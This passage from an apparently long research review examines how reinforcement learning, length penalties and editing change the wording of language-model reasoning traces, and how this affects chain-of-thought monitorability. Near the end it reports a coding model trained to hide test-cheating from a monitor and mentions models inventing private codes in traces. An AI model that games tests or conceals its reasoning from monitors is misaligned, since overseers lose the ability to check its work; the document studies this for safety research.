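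Their experiments give more direct evidence that reinforcement learning caused more drift than training on examples when the task was new to the model and training could not simply make existing behaviour more common. In one trace, a small Llama model trained on school mathematics confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Separate runs with the same starting model and data also developed different habits. This fits the prediction that changes without a length penalty vary from run to run, although different habits need not mean different amounts of redundancy.

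If each run drifts in its own way, even a model trained on the same tasks may struggle to read another's traces. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a remedy for models that exchange messages, in which they apply their terms to the same events and then reason only with those on which they rarely disagree. This method reduced disagreement by 72 to 96 percent in simulations and by 51 percent in fine-tuned language models. The test only checks agreement between models, so people could still misunderstand a term that passes.

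### From two networks to one

The signalling games leave out much of what shapes a reasoning trace. Their networks were small and had no pretraining, so they had no initial bias towards human language. Chaabouni and colleagues left open whether transformers would show the same preference for long strings. The translation networks had first learned English, but from a collection of talks, and their English was far weaker than a current language model's.

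The games also separate the sender from the receiver. A reasoning trace is closest to communication with oneself, which Peters and colleagues note the field does not study. The receiver in a signalling game needs the message because it has no access to the object, whereas a reasoning model still has access to the question and may answer correctly even when its trace is useless. Lewis and colleagues froze the receiver, which is impossible when the same weights write and read the text.

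A length penalty also has different effects in signalling games and reasoning traces. The sender in a signalling game gets the object as input before it emits the first symbol, so the penalty removes only symbols the receiver does not need. In a reasoning trace, the penalty can also remove steps of the computation.

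## Tests on finished models: removing or replacing the words

Experimenters can test which words in a reasoning trace help a trained model reach its answers by changing what it writes and checking whether the answers get worse. They can delete words, replace them with dots or tell the model to write fewer. If the answers stay equally accurate, the model did not need the missing words, at least for those problems. If accuracy falls, the cause is harder to identify.

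### Why an edited trace can mislead

A trace with half its words missing is unlike most of a model's training text, so the model may continue it badly even if it didn't need the missing words. A drop in accuracy can therefore mean that the model needed the deleted words, or only that the shortened trace was unfamiliar.

Even fluent rewrites are unfamiliar to the model. Wang and Reid (2026) tested this in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* with speculative decoding, in which one model drafts tokens and a second accepts or rejects each one according to how likely it was to write that token itself. The second model rejected the first token of all 335 wordy rewrites, even when the drafter was the same model with a different prompt. This result covers only how the rewrites began, but the model would not have written any of them. Jose's test in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible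 Chains of Thought*, which removed illegible passages from traces, has the same problem of unfamiliar text.

Deleting words can lower a model's accuracy just by making the trace unfamiliar, even if the words weren't needed, but unfamiliarity is unlikely to hide the loss if they were. Edits that leave accuracy unchanged are therefore easier to interpret than edits that lower it a lot. In one of Wang and Reid's tests, cutting a model's own 300-word traces to about 27 words, while keeping every operation and result, made no detectable difference to accuracy. With 300 cases, the test could have missed a loss of two or three points, but it rules out a large one. Accuracy did depend on what the traces said, because replacing one correct step with a wrong one lowered it by 5 to 20 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

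### Longer and shorter traces with the same plan

Wang and Reid's main experiment compares unedited traces. They sampled answers from 25 models many times per problem and selected pairs of traces in which one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. They kept only pairs that a language model, given both traces with the numbers masked, judged to follow the same plan. Without this condition, longer traces look harmful because models write more on attempts that are going badly. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 across all samples and close to zero when the plan was the same.

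The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the longer traces were on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. These differences depend on which pairs count as having the same plan, so Wang and Reid repeated the judging with Claude Opus 4.8.

| Models | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
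| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

Length helped only the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which were trained on a larger model's traces. Other developers' models with the same base, teacher and training recipe showed no such gain, so Wang and Reid regard the gain as peculiar to those weights. On the easier GSM8K problems, length also helped some models without reasoning training, including Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points.

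They then used a labelling model to sort the additional text by what it did, with categories such as elaborating, restating and checking. The model was not given information about which answers were right. If a kind of text helps, it should be more common in pairs where only the longer trace was right than in pairs where only the shorter one was. Elaboration and restatement were not more common in those pairs, but checking was, both in the DeepSeek models and in the other reasoning models. In the DeepSeek models, trying out a candidate answer in the original problem was also more common. Two analyses that only counted words gave results in the same direction.

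Redundant content therefore seems to help when it can catch an error, but not when it only repeats earlier content. That counts against the idea that restating a fact near where the model needs it prevents many retrieval errors, at least in problems of this size. The evidence on checking is weaker than an intervention would provide, because the experiments didn't control when each model checked. A model may check more often when it already has a correct result to confirm.

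In a second experiment, Wang and Reid did edit traces. They compared short and wordy rewrites of the same reasoning, with the numbers hidden so that the model could not copy the answer, and tested four models on eight sets of problems. The wordy version did better in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and problem set under at least one of two methods for checking that the rewrites were equivalent. The gain was typically 1 to 4 points, but results varied widely. The wordy version raised OLMo-2-7B's score by 27.6 points on a letter-joining task and lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's by 20.6 points on a coin-flip task.

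Masking the numbers more aggressively more than tripled the median advantage of the wordy version. Masking turns a short line such as "6 + 8 = 14" into a row of placeholders, while a sentence about buying eight more toys still indicates an addition. The words serve as a backup when the numbers are missing, but a model's trace normally keeps its numbers.

### Dots, counting and pauses

Extra words might also help by giving the model more forward passes, whatever the words mean. Researchers test this with filler, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer.

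In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained a small, 34-million-parameter transformer to decide whether a list of digit strings contains three whose digits in each position sum to a multiple of ten. For example, 15, 75 and 20 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 5 + 5 + 0 both equal 10. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, the model's accuracy was 66 percent when it had to answer immediately, little better than guessing, and 100 percent when dots came before the answer.

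The model needed worked examples to learn to use the dots. Half of its training examples wrote out the sums of pairs of strings, sums that a transformer can compute all at once. When it trained only on examples with dots, on slightly longer lists, it stayed at about 71 percent, no better than without dots. Worked examples whose later steps depended on earlier ones also failed to teach it to use the dots.

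Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, tested a "pause" token in a language model with a billion parameters. When they used pauses in both pretraining and later training, the model improved on eight of nine tasks. The gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a passage, but only one point on GSM8K, from 7.5 to 8.5 percent. Adding pauses only in the later training gave smaller gains on about five tasks and lowered the GSM8K score.

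Commercial models of that period, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from filler, but more recent ones do. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer mathematics problems without a trace, adding filler to the prompt, such as a count from 1 upwards, raised its accuracy from 45 to 51 percent. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports larger gains in open models that were not trained to use filler, although the examples in their prompts contained it. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 improved from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2 from 18 to 36 percent. Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, since the model cannot work on a question it has not yet read.

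Filler is still not equivalent to written working. Brauer and colleagues searched DeepSeek V3's activations for the intermediate values in the equations. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down. With dots instead, the values appeared across the filler, in the same order from earlier to later layers as when the model answered immediately. The dots seem to spread a single pass over more positions without lengthening the chain of steps, as one would expect from the expressivity theorems.

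This helps explain why filler works in these experiments but not in one by Wang and Reid, who gave six models GSM8K solutions of about 19 words. Padding the solutions to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Real reasoning of similar length was 2 to 25 points more accurate than the padded version. Dots can help a model that must answer immediately because it has few positions, but a model that already has the main steps gains more from further reasoning than from further positions. The experiments used different models and tasks, so this explanation is an inference, but it suggests that words like "so" and "the" contribute little as extra passes in a trace of several hundred tokens.

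### Telling the model to write less

The simplest way to shorten a trace is to ask. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried 31 instructions on mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on 500 problems from MMLU-Pro, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 80.8% (585) | 75.0% (506) |
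| Be concise | 80.4% (415) | 74.8% (418) |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79.4% (221) | 68.8% (189) |
| Do not use proper grammar | 78.8% (189) | 61.0% (119) |
| Do not use spaces or line breaks | 78.8% (248) | 66.2% (219) |
| Abbreviate as much as possible | 74.2% (275) | 56.6% (259) |
| Give only the final answer | 41.8% (9) | 32.4% (6) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that length matters far more than style, because nearly all the instructions fall on one curve relating length to accuracy. They propose that each question has a "token complexity" for a given model, and that the model answers correctly if its response has at least that many tokens and incorrectly if it has fewer. On one MATH-500 question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when it wrote more than about 53 tokens and wrong when it wrote fewer, under all but two of the 31 instructions.

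This rule correctly classified about 90 to 97 percent of responses across models and sets of problems. Some of that accuracy comes from the method itself, because Lee and colleagues chose each threshold to fit the same responses they then tested it on, and almost any low threshold fits a question that a model nearly always gets right.

Accuracy also depends on how a trace is shortened, not only on its length. GPT-4o mini used 37 percent more tokens when it abbreviated words than when it wrote only numbers and equations, yet was 12 points less accurate. Abbreviating can save letters without saving tokens, as with "Dg" for "Dog" in DeepSeek-V3.2's traces. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, abbreviating reduced accuracy no more than dropping grammar did.

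These instructions do not cleanly separate redundancy of form from redundancy of content. When told to avoid proper grammar, GPT-4o wrote two-thirds fewer tokens. It could not easily have saved that many by dropping function words alone, so it probably also left out explanations or checks. Its accuracy fell by only 2 points, which could be chance with 500 problems, so neither kind of redundancy can have mattered much to GPT-4o on these problems. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 14 points, but the experiment doesn't show whether the cause was missing grammar, missing steps or the unusual way of writing.

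Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, offer a clearer view of the last possibility. They asked models to keep each step to at most five words. If Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some away and has 12 left, the draft is "20 − x = 12; x = 20 − 12 = 8". It drops the sentences that restate the problem and announce a subtraction, but keeps the calculation. The table shows accuracy and average tokens on GSM8K, with and without worked examples in the prompt:

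| | Full reasoning | Short drafts | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples | 95.4% (205) | 91.1% (44) | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 94.8% (278) | 84.4% (76) | 56.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 95.8% (190) | 91.4% (40) | 64.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without examples | 90.4% (249) | 65.5% (74) | 61.9% |

Claude's drafts were nearly twice as long without examples as with them but 26 points less accurate, so a lack of tokens cannot explain the loss. Xu and colleagues suspect that such drafts are rare in training data and that models need examples to write good ones. The examples may also have helped by showing which steps to write down. Small models did much worse with drafts even when they had examples. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, fell from 70.7 to 52.5 percent.

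### Deleting words and training on what is left

Another way to reduce unfamiliarity is to train the model on shortened traces. In *TokenSkip*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2025) took a model's own correct traces, deleted the least important tokens and fine-tuned the model on the result. This tests whether a model can learn to do without the deleted words, not whether the original model was using them.

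The method depends on how one measures importance. One existing measure uses surprisal and would delete predictable tokens. Xia and colleagues rejected it partly because it rates tokens near the end of a sentence as unimportant. The result of a calculation often appears there, like the predictable 8 in the trace about pens. They instead used a small network trained on GPT-4's judgements of which tokens matter. It gave high scores to equations and low scores to connectives such as "so" and "since", so light pruning comes close to removing only redundancy of form.

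On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.2 percent with traces of 213 tokens. Cutting the traces by a fifth lowered the score by 1.9 points, and cutting them by nearly half lowered it by 8.0. On MATH-500, cutting a fifth lowered the score by 1.3 points, and cutting about two-fifths lowered it by 8.4. We would expect this pattern if the first deletions removed mostly connectives and later ones began to remove reasoning, though Xia and colleagues do not report the losses by type of word. The larger Qwen2.5-14B lost less than 0.4 points on GSM8K when its traces shrank from 313 to 181 tokens.

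Some of the deleted words may have had a function that the importance score did not capture. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) reports that TokenSkip can remove tokens that a model needs to end its reasoning, so the model fails to stop properly. Xia and colleagues also mention that many responses on MATH-500 reached the length limit. Part of the accuracy loss there may therefore come from responses that were cut off rather than from faulty reasoning.

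The shortened traces are harder to read. One began "break down Deanna 26 Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21", and Llama-3.1-8B expanded it into full sentences. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that shortened traces remain interpretable, but the expansion introduced equations such as M = D − 5, and the original trace had no such variables. A model can expand a shortened trace into fluent, correct reasoning that differs from the reasoning that was removed, and on a harder problem a reader might not notice.

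None of these experiments directly tested the prediction that checks matter more than function words, because none deleted equal numbers of each from the same traces. Wang and Reid's labels and the small harm from light pruning both support the prediction.

### How much of a trace is enough

Cutting a trace off partway leaves the wording of the remaining part intact. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, a study from Apple, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cut traces this way to find where they make progress. They define the "potential" of a partial trace as the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from there. They estimate it by having the model finish the trace 128 times, so 32 right answers give an estimated potential of 0.25.

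On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, 36 to 62 percent of correct traces contained a sudden large rise in the potential, depending on the model, and the potential rose steadily in only 15 to 45 percent. In one trace from Qwen2.5-7B, the potential fell when the model tried an inequality that did not help, then recovered when it identified a symmetry and found the root of an equation. Some rises came at steps that look trivial to a person, such as simple arithmetic that this model tended to get wrong.

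A stretch where the potential stays flat may still be necessary. Bachmann and colleagues point out that it may contain a long multiplication that the model can do reliably but still has to do. Deleting steps tests whether the model needs them, while the potential measures only how hard they are for it.

Qwen3-0.6B solved more AIME problems, including ones it had not solved before, when it continued from the first 20 percent of a trace by the larger and stronger Qwen3-32B. A single idea can make that much difference. For example, the identity n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)² reduces the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 to 28² + 3 × 28 + 1 = 869.

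Traces from GPT-OSS-20B, which writes quite differently, also helped Qwen3-0.6B, though less than traces from its own model family. A model can therefore sometimes use another model's trace even when the wording is unfamiliar. The result does not show how much of the benefit came from the words and how much from the ideas. Testing that would require a version of the same 20 percent with its function words removed.

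### Blocking a second language

Some models trained mainly on English and Chinese switch between the two within a trace. Switching keeps the meaning but makes the trace harder to follow for anyone who reads only one of the languages. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied this switching in QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages in 77 percent of its responses to Chinese versions of MATH-500 problems. Often the model switched for a single word, such as "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence. The Chinese equivalents are more ambiguous and take two tokens instead of one.

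Li and colleagues blocked English words but allowed mathematical notation, so the model had to answer Chinese questions in Chinese. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 points, although only about 4 percent of the tokens had been in English. But the same restriction raised accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of questions from Chinese university entrance exams. Li and colleagues suggest that the model is better at these questions in Chinese but switches to English out of habit.

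The accuracy loss on MATH-500 does not prove that the English words were helping. Whenever the model was about to write one, the block forced it to choose a less likely token, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may itself lower accuracy. The result on Gaokao Cloze shows that the restriction is not always harmful overall, but not how much of the loss on MATH-500 came from forcing less likely tokens.

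They therefore tried a gentler intervention, in which a small network used the model's activations to predict whether a particular switch would help. Blocking only the switches it predicted would be harmful, and forcing some it predicted would be helpful, raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on Gaokao Cloze. These gains varied considerably across five random splits of the data, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points.

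## Training experiments: how reinforcement learning changes the trace

Researchers compare the traces a model writes before and after reinforcement learning to find out what training removes. Deleting words from a finished trace shows only which words the model can do without. Some training experiments reward only correct answers, while others also penalize length.

### Longer traces without a length penalty

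*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The company skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples, and rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between two tags. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its responses grew steadily to thousands of tokens.

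DeepSeek also counted uses of ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and the total rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

This is weak evidence for the prediction that checks become more common when training does not penalize length. Longer responses have more room for such words, so a higher count does not mean checking took up a larger share of the trace. The surge in "wait" also came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, at step 8,200. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point. DeepSeek also used GRPO, which divides each response's loss by its length and can therefore pad incorrect responses.

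Training for correct answers can also shorten traces that start out long. *CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained two models with GRPO and no length penalty. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B grew from 864 to 963 tokens. Responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to write long traces by imitating R1, shrank from 3,811 to 3,081 tokens, while the model's accuracy rose by 4 points.

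### Mixed languages and what it cost to prevent them

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suspects the cause was the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not favour brevity, so the change in the traces looks more like drift than compression. DeepSeek used a KL penalty, but every 400 steps it replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero, so the penalty could slow the drift but did not limit how far the model moved in total.

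For R1, the model it released for general use, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. To test its effect, DeepSeek trained a smaller model of 7 billion parameters with and without this reward. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the reward, but its language consistency stayed stable when the reward was added. With the reward, the model scored about the same on one mathematics benchmark and slightly lower on one coding benchmark.

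The reward counts words regardless of meaning, so it cannot prevent semantic drift within one language. It also slightly favours wordiness. Adding 400 English words to the trace in the example raises the reward from 0.95 to 0.975.

DeepSeek also changed the text that R1 started from. It collected correct, readable R1-Zero traces, had people rewrite some in a conversational style, and gave those to a language model as examples for rewriting more. A model trained on these rewrites solved only 59.0 percent of AIME problems, a drop from R1-Zero that DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. After further training, R1 reached 79.8 percent, slightly above R1-Zero. For one of the later stages, DeepSeek generated about 600,000 new reasoning examples and filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

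The rewriting even changed the pronouns. R1-Zero tended to use "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 used "I" more often. Much of R1's readable style thus comes from the examples DeepSeek chose. This supports the prediction that a model picks up the style of the traces it is trained on before reinforcement learning.

### Which tokens training changes

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) concludes that a minority of tokens, those with high entropy, drives effective reinforcement learning for reasoning. These are the points where the model spreads probability across several possible next tokens.

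The update rule helps explain why. Before each token, the model scores every word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If it samples a word with probability p and the response has advantage A, the basic update pushes that word's score by A(1 − p). If it samples a different word, the push is −Ap. The average size of the push is 2p(1 − p)|A|. This is 0.5|A| for a word with a probability of 0.5, but about 0.02|A|, or 25 times smaller, for one with a probability of 0.99, such as "of" in a stock phrase.

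Most redundancy of form consists of such predictable words, so training for correct answers should leave them largely unchanged. Even a length penalty acts on them slowly, because the same factor shrinks its effect. But training can still remove them indirectly. At the start of a step, the model's probability may be split between a sentence and an equation. If training makes the equation more likely, it replaces the whole sentence more often, including the predictable words. A trace can therefore become clipped even though training hardly changed the probability of any individual "the" or "of".

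Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, examined more closely how reinforcement learning redistributes probability. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then on artificial reasoning traces, and finally on chess puzzles with a reward for solving them. The traces list possible continuations of the game and contain no natural language, so the researchers could judge every step of the reasoning but could not study what happens to function words.

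One hypothesis is that reinforcement learning simply sharpens the model's existing preferences by raising each probability to a power α greater than 1, then rescaling so they sum to 1. With α = 2, three options with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent would become about 78, 20 and 2 percent. Shen and colleagues found that training did sharpen preferences on average, but a single value of α fitted only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 percent into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move.

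If prose behaves similarly, common writing habits will usually become more common, as in Geodesic's simulation. But a rare notation could spread if it helped the model solve hard problems.

Training also changed the content of the chess traces. In the two runs that Shen and colleagues analysed in detail, the models came to consider more and better moves at each point but did not look further ahead. The additional text covered new options instead of repeating old ones.

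A similar comparison is possible for models that reason in English. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter coding model and releases versions saved after midtraining, after training on examples and after reinforcement learning. Researchers can give all three versions the same problems and see at which stage the wording changes.

### What a length penalty removes

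Anwar and colleagues deliberately compressed the traces of GPT-OSS-120B. They trained it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with eight responses per question. Response i earned

r_i = c_i − g × clip((ℓ_i − ℓ_med) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_med))

Here c_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ_i is the response's length, and ℓ_med and ℓ_max are the group's median and maximum lengths. The clip function keeps the penalty between 0 and 1. The factor g is 1 if all eight responses are correct and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to questions the model answers reliably.

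Suppose all eight responses are correct, with a median length of 600 tokens and a maximum of 1,200. A response of 600 tokens or fewer earns the full reward of 1, one of 900 tokens earns 0.5, and the longest earns nothing. As responses get shorter, the median falls too, so the pressure continues until the model starts making mistakes. The table shows accuracy, with the median number of reasoning tokens in brackets:

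| | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 50.4% (881) | 78.6% (258) | 77.9% (2,646) |
| After 100 steps | 46.5% (367) | 76.7% (115) | 60.8% (1,583) |
| After 200 steps | 44.3% (261) | 75.5% (89) | 58.8% (1,255) |

Traces shrank by about 70 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 53 percent on AIME, where problems need longer working. Although AIME traces shrank less, accuracy fell more, by 19 points compared with 6 on GPQA-Diamond. The model was trained to be brief only on science questions, so the switch that protects difficult questions was never applied to AIME problems. Brevity learned on one kind of problem can evidently carry over to another where it does more harm.

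In one of the study's examples, the compressed model answered a multiple-choice question about neural networks by noting that many of the options were false and that H was true. After training that restored some of the lost reasoning, it went through all ten options. Both answers were correct, but only the longer trace lets a reader check why the other options are wrong.

On an AIME problem, this loss led to a wrong answer. The model had to count the zeros of a function strictly between 0 and 2π. In the compressed trace, it checked whether any zeros fell on the excluded endpoints, but only in cases where none could. It therefore counted ten zeros in a case with nine and answered 150 instead of 149. Counting words such as "check" would have missed the problem, because the trace did contain a check, though a cursory one.

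A separate measurement counts against the prediction that a length penalty mainly removes passages that add little accuracy. Anwar and colleagues call a stretch of reasoning consequential if adding it changes the probability of the trace's final answer by more than 0.10. On GPQA-Diamond, compression cut the average trace from 71 sentences to 24. If it had mainly removed sentences with no effect, the density of consequential stretches should have risen sharply. Instead, it went from 29.0 to 26.4 percent, a difference within the margin of error. As with the "potential" that Bachmann and colleagues measured, though, a stretch can be necessary without changing the probability.

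Compression reduced coverage more than legibility. On GPQA-Diamond, the average coverage score fell from 3.67 to 3.24 on the 0-to-4 scale. The combined monitorability score fell from 3.79 to 3.48, which implies that legibility fell only from roughly 3.9 to 3.7. A language model gave these scores, and people may find clipped prose harder to follow than the scores suggest. Still, the main problem seems to have been missing steps in a trace that remained readable.

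The average understates the decline in the worst traces. When Anwar and colleagues took only the least monitorable of four traces for each question, the score fell by 0.50, from 3.64 to 3.14, compared with 0.31 for the average trace.

### Cutting content instead of length

A length penalty is the same for a useful step and a pointless repetition with the same number of tokens. CLORE, a method from Wu and colleagues, is meant to distinguish them. During training, a separate language model edits each correct response by deleting repetition, illegible or irrelevant passages, and any text after the solution is settled. If the edited version still has the right answer, training makes it more likely relative to the original. CLORE is used alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, with or without a length-control method.

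Wu and colleagues tested CLORE with GRPO and with three such methods. DAPO, in the version they used, penalizes responses that exceed a length budget. Training Efficient rewards responses that are short compared with others to the same question, and ThinkPrune removes reasoning beyond a set budget. The table gives average accuracy over the five sets of mathematics problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

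| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% (3,811) | 23.8% (864) |
| GRPO | 52.2% (3,081) | 43.8% (963) |
| GRPO with CLORE | 52.3% (2,460) | 45.7% (597) |
| DAPO | 53.0% (2,461) | 33.3% (605) |
| DAPO with CLORE | 51.3% (1,966) | 44.0% (568) |
| Training Efficient | 51.7% (2,816) | 38.4% (347) |
| Training Efficient with CLORE | 51.6% (2,640) | 37.4% (257) |
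| ThinkPrune | 50.3% (2,723) | 44.1% (755) |
| ThinkPrune with CLORE | 52.1% (2,302) | 43.3% (547) |

Adding CLORE to GRPO cut token use by 20 percent on the first model and 38 percent on the second without lowering average accuracy, so the deleted material must have contributed little on these problems. Wu and colleagues also report that the trained models wrote less of all three kinds of text the editor removes.

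How much it matters which text training removes seems to depend on the model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote about 2,460 tokens with either GRPO plus CLORE or DAPO alone, with about the same accuracy. Its long traces probably contained so much dispensable text that DAPO's crude penalty could shorten them without cutting much else. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote about 600 tokens with either method, but was 12 points more accurate with GRPO plus CLORE. DAPO also differs from GRPO in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

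A limitation of CLORE is that it edits only correct responses. A second check looks superfluous when the first result was right, but the same habit of checking might correct a wrong first result in another response. A model that learns to stop early could lose that habit. The stable accuracy suggests that this loss was small on average, but these problems are much shorter than the tasks on which errors accumulate.

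CLORE removes passages, not articles or verb endings, so it reduces redundancy of content but leaves redundancy of form mostly intact. It also deletes illegible text, so it could make traces both shorter and easier to read.

### When monitorability improves without a reward for it

Earlier studies had reported that monitorability often rises early in reinforcement learning, although it is not part of the reward. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) investigated when this happens. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, or mixtures of these, and rewarded only correct answers and the right format.

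The experiments measured monitorability mainly by adding hints to questions and having a monitor judge from the trace whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it clears. A monitor that catches 70 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and one that flags every answer scores 0 because it clears none.

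The gains depended heavily on the training data:

| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The calculation exaggerates the contrast between early and late training. Xiong and colleagues took the best score from the first 300 steps, which is partly luck, and measured later gains against that peak. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Instruction-following tasks require an answer to satisfy explicit constraints, and they suggest that this teaches a model to keep its reasoning and answer consistent. Among models without this training, the ability to follow instructions had little or even a negative relation to monitorability, so that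 ability alone was not enough.

The smaller model scored 0.39 on average after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. Correct answers are rare on hard problems, so training has less to reinforce.

Lower entropy usually went with higher monitorability. On medical questions, the correlation between the two across versions of the smaller model was about −0.82. In these experiments, training without a length penalty therefore tended to increase statistical redundancy, and the monitor did better. But entropy here measures how predictable the text is to the model, not to a human reader. Both quantities also change during training, so one may not cause the other.

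The gain may also be weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. In the more monitorable versions, both the trace and the answer attended more to the question, while the answer tended to attend less to the trace. Such a trace could mention the hint without having produced the answer. To test this, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed with it. Versions of Qwen3-4B that did well on the hint test mostly did well on this one too, but for the smaller model the agreement was weaker outside mathematics.

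When Xiong and colleagues raised the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, average monitorability dropped from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly. They suspect that the higher limit encouraged diffuse or repetitive reasoning. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that compressing GPT-OSS-120B's traces lowered monitorability. A maximum length affects only the longest responses, while the penalty in that experiment pushed every reliable answer below the group's median length. The studies also measured different things, since a trace can reveal the influence of a hint and still omit most of the working. Cutting repetition may help a monitor until training starts to cut reasoning steps as well.

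### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

Anwar and colleagues then tried to restore what compression had removed. Their reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it measures how much the trace tells an observer about the output beyond what the question already does. For a question x, the model writes n traces z_1 to z_n, each followed by an output o_i. The reward for trace i is

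r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

The first term is the log probability of the output given its own trace. The second uses the output's average probability across all n traces. Dividing by |o_i|, the number of tokens in the output, prevents long outputs from dominating.

Suppose the model writes four traces, and a ten-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.25)/10, or about 0.12. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be 0, because the trace would not help predict it. The model's own probabilities measure how well each trace predicts the output, so the calculation needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour.

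The model could raise the reward by inventing a private code, so Anwar and colleagues penalize it for changing which outputs follow a given trace. This discourages it from giving old words new meanings. They also cap the reward for the most informative quarter of traces, so that training concentrates on the rest. Without the penalty, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 27.4 percent instead of 46.6 percent, and traces were nearly four times as long.

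Used together with the penalty, the reward raised the compressed model's monitorability on GPQA-Diamond from 3.48 to 3.66, recovering 56 percent of the loss. The median trace grew from 261 to 384 tokens, so the model kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. On AIME, the reward recovered only 24 percent of the loss. A model could score well by copying its answer into the trace, but monitorability hardly changed when the researchers deleted such copies.

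A simpler reward for every token in the trace worked even better on this measure, recovering about 70 percent of the lost monitorability on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME, although the traces used more tokens. Compression had mostly removed reasoning that the model could still write out, so rewarding longer traces restored much of it.

Grading traces directly carries a different risk from penalizing their length: models can learn to hide what the grader dislikes, and making the traces longer does not always repair the damage. Anwar and colleagues trained a coding model to evade a monitor in this way, until the monitor caught only 1.4 percent of the programs that cheated on their tests. Rewarding length raised the share caught to 3.9 percent. The mutual-information reward raised it to 37.4 percent with traces of about the same length, and the model also cheated much less often.

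## Measurements on open models: are traces getting denser?

Training experiments show how a known reward affects a few models, while released open-weight models reflect developers' full training recipes, including midtraining and any length penalties. If those recipes compress language, each token of a trace should carry more information than a token of ordinary model output.

### Token frequencies in Qwen3

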